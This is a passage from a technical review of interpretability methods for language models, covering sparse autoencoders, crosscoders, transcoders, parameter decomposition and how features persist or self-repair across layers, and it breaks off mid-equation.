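Researchers fit SAEs, crosscoders and both kinds of transcoder to activations, which a model produces by applying its weights to texts. Patterns in the activations can therefore come from the texts as well as from the model. Lucius Bushnaq, Bilal Chughtai, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues argue that decomposing one layer's activations alone is likely to pick up patterns that come from the texts. They consider methods that read several layers an improvement, but doubt that the standard versions are enough. They decompose the weights instead.

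### Patterns that the model does not use

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes two kinds of features. Features of the activations give the shortest description of what one layer contains, while features of the model give the simplest causal graph of the whole computation.

Suppose a layer represents four objects, a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one latent ("red square") or with two ("red" and "square"). The sparsity penalty is lower with one latent per object, so the SAE learns four latents, none of which matches the separate colours and shapes that later layers read. In other cases, separate latents are sparser. If three features from each of two groups are usually active, the SAE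 needs six active latents to describe them separately and nine to describe the pairs. The model need not use the sparser description in either case.

In another example, an MLP approximates x² with ten neurons. Their activations span ten dimensions, but the MLP's output weights use only one direction among them. The other nine are by-products, and only the output weights show which direction matters. A large MLP might compute 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons. An SAE would then find many by-product directions that look interpretable because they are active on roughly the right inputs.

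The essay describes crosscoders and transcoders as steps in the right direction because they use information from more than one place in the model. A reader's comment shows why this isn't enough. Suppose all the inputs lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and an MLP rotates the plane by 90 degrees, turning (x, y) into (−y, x). The MLP would rotate points off the curve too, so the curve comes from the data and plays no part in the computation. A crosscoder trained on both sides of the MLP would still divide the curve into segments and give each segment a latent, with one decoder vector before the rotation and another after it. A transcoder would predict the rotated segments from the original ones. Both could have a low error, and their latents would look like features that several layers share. In reply, one of the essay's writers agreed that the standard versions of both methods have this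 problem.

The essay's examples show that the error is possible, not how often it occurs, and the writer conceded that they are not conclusive. One commenter pointed out that researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing it and watching the output. This can expose some of the false features, but only after a decomposition has produced them. Another argued that a dictionary may find the right features even if it divides them differently from the model. The writer answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error at all. The commenter agreed, but replied that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is still useful and much harder to work out from neurons. A third objection applies to weights as much as to activations. A researcher who fully understands how a circuit separates A from B still can't judge whether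 it is safe without knowing what A and B are, and that requires data.

### How a component can span layers

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ*, and writes it as a sum of components. Each component $P_c$ is a vector of the same length, so it can have nonzero entries in any of the network's weight matrices. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single component can contain the weights of all those neurons, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer first.

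*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output.
2. Keep the most influential components, drop the rest, and run the network again with the sum of the kept components as its weights.
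3. Adjust the components so that the two outputs match, all the components together add up to the original weights, and each kept component is simple.

In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

$$\Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x;\theta^*),\ f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c s_c P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_c s_c \sum_\ell \|P_{c,\ell}\|_p^p$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 for a kept component and 0 for the others, and D measures the difference between the two outputs. The last term is a proxy for the total rank of the matrices in the kept components. A rank-one matrix reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so a component with low total rank does little.

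The loss approximates the number of bits needed to list the parts of the network used on an input. With 1,024 components, listing one takes 10 bits to name it, plus α bits for each rank-one piece in it. Suppose the network always uses a piece in layer 12 together with a piece in layer 13. Listing them as two components takes 20 + 2α bits, while listing them as one takes 10 + 2α. The saving is the same whether the pieces are in one layer or two. If the network often uses one piece without the other, merging them adds α bits each time, and separate components may take fewer bits overall.

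Decomposing weights also avoids the problem with the rotated curve. A transcoder can keep adding latents for ever smaller segments of the curve, but the components of a weight decomposition have to add up to the weights, which contain only a rotation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that for any such linear map, the loss is lowest when one component performs the whole map. The method still needs data, because which components count as necessary depends on the inputs used in training.

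### A function split between two MLPs

The paper tested APD on the toy network mentioned earlier, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each of its 100 inputs is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network should return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random embedding matrix writes the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads the outputs from the stream. Together, the two matrices roughly supply the $x_i$ term. The two MLPs, with 25 neurons each, must compute the 100 ReLU functions.

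The researchers decomposed the weights of both MLPs, starting with 200 components so that 100 could become unused. They trained the components to reproduce the neurons' activations as well as the network's output. To find which neurons compute a function, they multiplied how strongly each neuron reads an input by how strongly it writes to the matching output.

APD recovered components that mostly corresponded to single functions and used the same important neurons in both MLPs as the original network. The researchers then ablated a random half of the components. The output changed only slightly when they spared the component for the active input, but the error was large when they ablated it.

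Some components computed two functions instead of one, which happened more often than in a version of the network with a single MLP. Other functions were spread over several components. The researchers attribute this spreading to a setting that kept an average of 1.28 components per input, although only one input is active on average. Lowering the setting to 1 reduced the spreading but produced more components with two functions. Restricting each component to rank one in each layer prevented components from computing two functions and almost eliminated the spreading.

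The experiment directly tests cross-layer superposition, since the network computes each function in one step using neurons in two layers. It doesn't show whether APD can separate the steps of a multi-step circuit, because the network has no such circuits.

APD had more trouble with a second network, whose weights the researchers set by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. Each function used ten neurons spread across two MLPs. APD mostly separated the four functions, but it put some of the output weights for two of them in the wrong components. Small changes in the settings made training fail, and the published result is a cherry-picked run.

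The paper suggests that the simplicity penalty may be partly to blame, because rank is defined for one matrix at a time. If all the neurons for a function of one input are in one MLP, the component has rank one in the MLP's input matrix and rank one in its output matrix, so its total rank is 2. If half of the neurons move to the next MLP, the total is 4, although the computation is the same. Training uses a smoother penalty, which makes the difference smaller. With p = 0.9, as in the experiment with 100 functions, an even split raises the penalty by about 46%. APD can find components that span layers, but its loss still favours components that don't.

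### From toy networks to a language model

APD was also too expensive for real models. Every component can be as large as the whole network, so in the worst case the memory needed grows with the square of the number of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, later in 2025, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W_\ell \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

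Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The method also closed a loophole. A researcher could invent a separate small network for every training input, then add one last component that makes the sum equal the original weights. Every input would then need only one component, but the components would be a lookup table and show nothing about how the network works. To exclude such solutions, the method requires that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination, not just all at once, without ruining the output. The lookup table fails this requirement because bringing back some of the components for other inputs would ruin the output.

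A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, giving it a score g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. A subcomponent therefore stays intact if g = 1, and can be weakened by any amount or removed if g = 0.

Random combinations of subcomponents rarely include the one that changes the output most, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for such combinations in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They also penalise subcomponents that are needed on many tokens, to discourage one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs.

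They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows the model's prediction loss when different parts of the decomposition are in place. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

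| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the original model, but the ones marked as needed leave out much of what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained PLTs and CLTs on the same model. VPD lost less accuracy than either for a given number of active units when each method used its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when they trained all three for the same objective.

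VPD showed less feature splitting than PLTs and CLTs. When the researchers allowed between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But the number of active PLT and CLT latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

VPD also works on attention. One subcomponent of a query matrix and one of a key matrix together made several heads in layer 1 attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between them destroyed that attention in all of those heads. VPD therefore found a computation spread across the heads of one layer, which has been difficult with dictionaries.

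### Do separate matrices bring the layer-local problem back?

Each VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so VPD still splits a computation shared across layers into separate subcomponents. If the MLPs of layers 12, 13 and 14 each write a third of "Denmark", VPD needs at least six subcomponents, because each MLP has an input matrix and an output matrix.

Even so, VPD analyzes the layers together. It tests all the subcomponents against the model's final output, and the network that estimates their importance reads activations from every layer. VPD also ablates subcomponents in several matrices at once, which matters for weak contributions such as the four "Denmark" vectors of length 0.3 that separate dictionaries dropped. Removing one of them might barely change the output, but the adversarial search can remove all four together. A feature that persists across layers doesn't create duplicate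 subcomponents either, because a layer that neither reads nor writes "Denmark" needs no subcomponent for it.

Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents after training, using a description-length rule like the one behind APD, to recover components that span matrices. They rarely used the groups in their analysis because the individual subcomponents were already interpretable, and they do not list a component spanning several layers among their contributions. The clearest evidence that parameter decomposition can find such components therefore still comes from the toy network with 50 neurons.

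The grouping depends on which subcomponents the model needs on the same tokens, so it can fail to separate parallel steps from sequential ones, which matters for the five histories. Three MLPs that write "Denmark" in parallel would form a group. A subcomponent that turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" and a later one that turns "Denmark" into "say Denmark" might also form a group, if the model always needs both together. Researchers would have to look at the connections between the subcomponents to tell the two cases apart. The grouping also misses circuits whose parts work on different tokens, including many attention circuits.

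### Robustness, settings and scale

VPD's claim to faithfulness depends on the model's predictions changing little when any combination of unneeded subcomponents is removed, and so far this holds only up to a point. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference between circuits that play no real part in an output. But they have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough, and they expect better searches during training to increase it.

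The method also remains sensitive to its settings. The decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly if the penalty on needed subcomponents is too high, and too many subcomponents are needed at once if the penalty is too low. Researchers usually have to adjust this penalty and two learning rates for each new model, and often several other settings.

VPD relies on each token needing few subcomponents. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised the more basic worry that the circuits that matter most, such as those behind a deceptive plan, might be active on most tokens. According to the reply, VPD found the two attention subcomponents above even though they are needed on nearly every token, but it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

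The announcement describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) reports that VPD has worked only on the four-layer model, and that on larger models its components are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing. The paper proposes a more scalable replacement that ties the decomposition of the weights back to activation space.

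## Is a feature found at many layers one feature?

Researchers who decompose activations have to decide whether a "Denmark" direction at layer 12 and another at layer 20 are the same feature, a question that decomposing weights largely avoids. If most features last for many layers, separate dictionaries for each layer list the same features repeatedly. If most last for only one or two, a joint dictionary may merge distinct features.

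### Same direction or same inputs

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to all 12 layers of BERT, with a single direction per entry. With this method, a feature counts as the same at two layers only if its direction is the same at both, whereas with a crosscoder it counts as the same if it is active on the same inputs.

Drift makes the two criteria disagree. Suppose the "Denmark" vector turns by 30 degrees at each layer but is active on exactly the same texts throughout:

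| Layer | Direction of "Denmark" | Cosine with the previous layer | Cosine with layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (1, 0) | – | 1 |
| 13 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 14 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 15 | (0, 1) | 0.87 | 0 |

This is one feature if we judge it by its inputs, but if we judge it by direction, the answer depends on which layers we compare. With a threshold of 0.8, the feature's direction at each layer matches its direction at the next, but its direction at layer 12 doesn't match those at layers 14 and 15. A dictionary with one direction per entry could describe all four layers with two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and would then appear to show one feature fading while another grows. The 2024 crosscoder experiment found latents like this, whose vectors changed direction quickly across layers while the feature stayed strong.

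A direction can also stay the same across layers while the inputs that activate it narrow. One entry in Yun and colleagues' dictionary was active on the word "left". At layer 0, the examples that activated it most strongly included a left hand, the left wing of a party and a man who left his family in Italy. By layer 2 most of the strongest examples used "left" in the sense of departing, and by layer 4 all of them did. At layer 4, this activation alone separated "left" as a verb from its other uses in a hand-labelled corpus with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A single crosscoder latent can't represent this change, because its one activation is shared by every layer.

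The better criterion depends partly on the purpose. Reusing a probe or an edit at another layer requires the direction to match, and a probe trained on layer 12 in the table would detect nothing at layer 15. For counting what the model represents, matching by inputs is more sensible. Neither criterion includes what later layers do with the feature, so two steps of a circuit that always occur together can be mistaken for one feature.

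### How long latents last

Two studies from 2024 matched SAE latents between layers, and at first sight they disagree. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched latents by their activations. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using existing SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer, and correlated each latent's activations with those of every latent in the next layer. They took a correlation of at least 0.95 as a sign that a feature had passed through. This let them follow a "panic" latent from layer 0 to layer 5. But at each layer, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

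Some of these latents seem to have combined into new ones. When a latent for Estonia was active at layer 2, two layer-1 latents were almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for place names in Estonia. Others became more specialised. A layer-2 latent responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court. These links are correlations, and when Balcells and colleagues ablated latents, the correlation between two latents only weakly predicted how much one affected the other.

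A latent can also disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn the feature. Balcells and colleagues looked for such missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE didn't reconstruct, and found no sign of them. But they searched along the old latent's direction, so they could have missed a feature whose direction had changed between layers.

Some evidence suggests that later SAEs miss things that earlier ones capture. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tried to predict the reconstruction error of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using linear regressions on the outputs of SAEs for the preceding residual stream, attention block and MLP. Each regression explained 6–10% of the variance in the error. The earlier SAEs also explained 4–14% of the part of the error that no linear function of layer 20's own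 activations could predict.

If a "Denmark" latent at layer 19 helps predict what the SAE at layer 20 leaves out, "Denmark" may still be present at layer 20, and someone comparing the two layers' latents would wrongly conclude that it had disappeared. Features missed in this way can explain only a small part of the error, though. The reconstructions of these SAEs are also about 10% too short, so the error contains a little of every feature, including those that both SAEs found. This may also account for some of the predictable part of the error.

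Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared weights, without running any text through the model. Their method pairs each latent i at layer A with one latent π(i) at layer B, choosing the pairing that minimises the total squared distance between the vectors:

$$\sum_i \big\| W_{dec,i}^{A} - W_{dec,\pi(i)}^{B} \big\|^2$$

They first rescaled the vectors to account for the residual stream's growth, and added a similar term for the encoders. Using only the decoders worked about as well as using both, but the encoders worked poorly by themselves. They applied the method to SAEs with about 16,000 latents on each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. When they started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

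Before layer 10, the descriptions of paired latents almost never matched, but this doesn't necessarily mean that features change faster there. The SAEs for the first five layers had between 59 and 141 active latents per token, and when Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more equal numbers, the paired latents approximated the next layer's activations better. A one-to-one pairing also cannot show a latent splitting or merging, as the "evidence" and "Estonia" latents seem to do. Following a latent through a chain of neighbouring pairs worked for nearby layers but became unreliable over longer distances. Mistakes in individual pairings would cause this, and so would gradual drift, as in the Denmark table, where each step looks like a match.

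The two results conflict less than they seem to. Two latents can have matching descriptions without a correlation of 0.95, and one layer is a larger share of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, than of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26.

Both studies also need a baseline for how often latents fail to match between two dictionaries trained on the same layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of per-layer transcoders, differing only in their random starting weights, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents, only about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million latents, the number was 22,000. These figures don't carry over directly to the SAEs above, because they come from transcoders and a different matching rule. But if most latents can "disappear" between two dictionaries for one layer, we can learn little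 about the model from the same loss between layers 12 and 13.

### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so each latent has one direction, as in the BERT dictionary, but can be active at some layers and not others. They expected latents to become active at one layer and stay active at later ones.

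To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads across layers. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. Across both tokens, its average layer is 6 and the variance is 9, but within each token the variance is 0. If the latent were equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 both within each token and overall.

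In the Pythia models, a latent's spread across layers within a single token was only about 1–10% of its total spread. That total was large, at 54–88% of the variance across all latents together. So the models use the same direction at many layers, but on any one token a latent is usually active at only one or a few of them.

That is hard to explain if features simply persist from layer to layer. One possible explanation is that a feature's direction drifts between layers, which would activate a different latent at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a linear map for each layer that translates its activations into roughly the form they take at the final layer. With the lens, latents stayed active over more layers on a single token, but the change was modest. The test doesn't rule out drift, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final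 prediction and may not align features that have little to do with the next token.

The SAE's sparsity could also be responsible, because it keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer. If "Denmark" keeps the same length while the rest of the stream grows, it will fall out of the top 32 even though later layers can still read it. The length of a run of activity is therefore a lower limit on how long the feature lasts.

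Lawson and colleagues started with a design closer to a crosscoder, which joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and described them with one set of latents. They abandoned it because it couldn't show at which layer a latent became active. They also doubted that one description should cover both early layers, which mostly represent the token itself, and later layers, which represent more of its context.

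### Two measures of how far a latent spans

A crosscoder is supposed to find the features that layers share. *fmxcoders* (May 2026) tests whether it does, with two measures that can give very different results. Norm coherence looks at where a latent writes. It divides the total length of the latent's decoder vectors by the length of the longest one:

$$c_i^{\,norm} = \frac{\sum_\ell \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|}{\max_\ell \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|}$$

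Functional coherence looks at what a latent reads. The researchers set one layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input and measure the average relative change in the latent's activation, $S_i^\ell$. They repeat this for each layer and calculate

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|z_i - z_i^{(\text{without } \ell)}|}{z_i}\right], \qquad c_i^{\,func} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

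The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Both measures range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally.

Take a "Denmark" latent in a crosscoder over eight layers, with an activation of 10:

| Layer | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of decoder vector | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
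| Contribution to the activation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lengths add up to 7.4 and the longest is 1, so norm coherence is 7.4. Removing layer 12 from the input halves the activation, removing layer 13 lowers it by a fifth, and removing any other layer lowers it by a twentieth. Functional coherence is therefore (0.5 + 0.2 + 6 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 2. The latent writes to all eight layers, but its activation depends mostly on layer 12.

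Standard crosscoders look much like this example. On eight layers of Pythia-410M, their latents averaged more than 7 for norm coherence and about 2 for functional coherence. *fmxcoders* concludes that crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. It attributes this to each layer having separate weights, with nothing to connect them, and to the loss being no higher for a latent that reads only one layer.

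### Factorised weights and random masking

The proposed remedy makes two changes. The first is to build the weights for all layers from shared parts. The encoder weight for dimension j of the stream, latent i and layer ℓ becomes

$$W_{enc}[j, i, \ell] = \mathrm{Tr}\,(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell)$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. Only $B_i$ belongs to the latent. All latents share the matrices for dimensions and layers, so a training step that changes $C_{12}$ affects how every latent reads layer 12. The decoder has the same form.

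The second change is masking, which sets each layer's activations to zero in the encoder's input with 5% probability for each token. The dictionary must still reconstruct the original activations. A latent that reads only layer 12 therefore fails on 5% of the tokens where it should be active, while one that reads eight layers equally loses an eighth of its input when one of those layers is masked.

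The researchers trained all versions on eight middle layers of four models, with 16,384 latents. They then tested how well the single best latent could separate the classes in six tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a review's sentiment. These are the average F1 scores, with SAEs trained on one layer for comparison:

| Model | One-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
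|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both new versions also had roughly 25–50% lower reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder. Using factorisation and masking together doubled the average functional coherence on Pythia-410M to about 4, but neither change raised it alone.

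GPT-4o mini also judged what the latents respond to. It found 128 to 405 latents per standard crosscoder that clearly stood for a concept, and 1,195 to 3,319 in the factorised and masked versions. In the masked version for Gemma 2 2B, latents with high functional coherence included ones for supernatural beings and verbs of advocacy, while a digit detector scored 1.

### Reading many layers is not computing in many layers

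Functional coherence is a property of the crosscoder's encoder. The researchers set layer 12 to zero in the crosscoder's input after the language model has finished its computation, so the result can't show which of the model's layers produced "Denmark".

If layer 9 writes a vector for "Denmark" and the vector stays in the stream through layer 16, a crosscoder can get all the information it needs from any one of those eight layers. A crosscoder feature that reads from one layer and writes to all eight then accurately describes a feature that spans eight layers, with a norm coherence of 8 and a functional coherence of 1. Reading more layers would average out little of the interference from other features, because layer 13's stream contains everything in layer 12's. A digit detector, for example, needs only one reading because the token's identity is available from the start.

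Masking trains the dictionary on the same operation that functional coherence uses as its test, so we would expect the score to rise. The effect on reconstruction error is more informative. Raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% on Pythia-410M increased the error by only about 5%. The dictionary can evidently get much the same information from several layers, as persistence predicts.

The probing results also don't support the idea that depending on more layers makes latents better. On Pythia-410M, factorisation alone raised the F1 score from 47.4 to 74.3 while functional coherence stayed at about 2, so the improvement didn't come from latents depending on more layers. Adding masking doubled functional coherence but lowered the F1 score to 68.1. The unmasked version also probed best on the other three models. The judge's counts can't separate the effects of factorisation and masking,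 because they compare the standard crosscoder only with the version that has both.

Factorisation also does little to restrict the latents at the sizes used. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary latent has 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 encoder weights. In the factorised version, each latent's own matrix $B_i$ has 545 × 32 = 17,440 entries. The gain may therefore come more from how the shared weights change training than from any structure they impose.

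The comparison with SAEs also puts the crosscoders at a disadvantage. Each SAE had 64 active latents per token to rebuild one layer, while each crosscoder had 64 to rebuild all eight. Eight SAEs together would have had 512 active latents per token, and eight times as many latents in total as one crosscoder. The crosscoders' low scores are therefore weak evidence that joint training is worse. The comparison between the standard and factorised crosscoders is fairer because both had the same number of active latents, though each result comes from a single training run.

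The SAE settings come from *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same five researchers. For Gemma 2 2B, *PolySAE* used layer 19, which is outside the crosscoder's range of layers 9 to 16. It also reports better SAEs, which keep the 64 strongest latents on every token, whereas the SAEs in the table keep an average of 64 per token across a batch. The *PolySAE* ones scored 71.2 on Pythia-410M and 75.9 on Pythia-1.4B, above the factorised and masked crosscoder on both models but below the unmasked one.

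Koromilas and colleagues then changed the decoder of a one-layer SAE so that it could also use products of active latents. For example, the latents for "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction for Starbucks that neither adds alone. The best versions scored 78.0 on GPT-2 small, 77.3 on Pythia-410M and 81.9 on Pythia-1.4B, close to or above the best crosscoder for each model. On Gemma 2 2B the best version scored 69.4, far below the crosscoder's 81.9, though at a different layer. Changing the dictionary can therefore improve the score on this test by ten points or more without using any other layer.

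### How much cross-layer latents write to later layers

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need a different measure, because each latent reads only one layer by design. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured what share of a latent's writing goes to later layers. For a latent i that reads at layer ℓ, the ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{k > \ell} \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to k}\|^2}{\sum_{k \geq \ell} \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to k}\|^2}$$

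They applied it to two open CLTs, one for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B and one for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They also measured how closely each latent's encoder matched that of a single neuron in the MLP it reads from. Latents that resembled no neuron generally had ratios above 0.8, while late layers had a distinct group of neuron-like latents with ratios of around 0.5. The ratio fell as the match to a neuron became closer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

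A latent can have a ratio above 0.8 just because several layers follow it. In a 16-layer model, a latent that wrote equally long vectors to every layer it could reach would have a ratio of 0.94 at the first layer, 0.8 at layer 12 and 0.5 at layer 15. If later MLPs write longer vectors, as they must to stay in proportion to a growing residual stream, the ratios are higher still. However, depth can't explain the difference between neuron-like latents and others in the same layer.

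Shabalin and Piotrowski tentatively suggest that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model. Using per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, they compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which show how outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone gave the same figure, while all the other latents together gave about 0.05. If the latents that resemble no neuron don't follow the MLP's computation, and they are also the ones that write most to later layers, there is reason to doubt that the cross-layer writing is faithful.

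That inference has gaps. The Jacobian result comes from per-layer transcoders on another model, and nobody has shown that it holds for CLTs. If features are in superposition across neurons, a real feature needn't resemble any single neuron. A latent that represents a whole amplification chain should write to later layers, because that is how a CLT describes the chain. The ratio is the same whether the latent represents a chain, a computation shared by several layers, or a shortcut past a step. Even the neuron-like latents put about half of their squared length into later layers, although a neuron writes only to its own layer. That half must represent what later MLPs add when the neuron is active.

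### Experiments that could settle it

The most basic missing experiment is a control for the dictionaries. Researchers could train two SAEs on layer 12 and two on layer 13, all with the same number of active latents, then compare how well features match within each layer with how well they match between layers. Only a difference between those two results would reflect a change in the model. Reporting direction and inputs separately would also distinguish a feature whose direction changed from one that came to respond to fewer inputs, as the "left" entry did.

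Joint dictionaries would be more informative if researchers trained them on MLP outputs, which *fmxcoders* does not test. A persistent feature appears in every later layer of the residual stream, but only in the output of the MLP that wrote it. If several MLPs each add to "Denmark", the feature would appear in each of their outputs, and a latent that needed to read several of them would be stronger evidence that several layers contribute to the feature. To distinguish an amplification chain from cross-layer superposition, researchers would still have to remove one layer's output from the next layer's input.

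Researchers could test the measures on a small network whose features are already known. It could contain one feature that persists across layers, one that drifts, one that two layers write jointly and one that a later layer derives from another feature. If a measure gives the persistent feature and the jointly written one the same score, researchers can't use it to tell which of the two they have found in a language model.

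Whether two directions are one feature also depends on how later layers use them. Suppose a researcher replaces "Denmark" with "Norway" at layer 12, and in a second run makes the same replacement at layer 20, using that layer's direction. If the two directions are the same feature, both replacements should have much the same effect on the layers after 20. If the effects differ, some layer in between has used "Denmark" for something else, even if the two directions are active on identical texts.

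## What removing or editing one layer can and cannot show

The result of an ablation or an edit at one layer depends on how the other layers respond.

Suppose attention layer 18 adds 2.0 to the logit for "Denmark", the score that the model turns into a probability. When a researcher removes the layer's output, layer 20 adds 1.4 that it doesn't normally add. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the ablation understates layer 18's contribution by 70%. If layer 20 instead added back the full 2.0, removing layer 18 would not change the logit. Removing only layer 20 would not change it either, because layer 20 normally adds nothing, so someone testing one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters.

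| Removed | Fall in score if layer 20 can add back 1.4 | Fall in score if layer 20 can add back 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Layer 18's direct effect is 2.0, which is what its output adds to the score while every other layer's output stays the same. Its total effect is 0.6, which includes the response of later layers. A component can also have a large total effect and no direct effect. For example, a "Copenhagen" feature at layer 8 may add nothing directly to the score of "Denmark", but a later layer may depend on that feature to produce "Denmark".

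### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two, and found that "backup" heads partly took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with its output on other prompts, and compared the block's direct and total effects.

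For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a block should also harm the later blocks that depend on it. Removing attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, the same proportion as in the example above. Wang and colleagues had suspected that this compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

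Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect, self-repair, in single attention heads on ordinary text. They ran several models on up to a million tokens and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. Part of the self-repair came from a few neurons that normally cancelled some of the head's output and cancelled less after the replacement. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron of the 11,008 in its layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

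### Rescaling that looks like repair

Some apparent self-repair involves no response from any later layer. It comes from the final layer normalisation. A head's output often points partly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, the score changes by

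$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\mathrm{direct}$$

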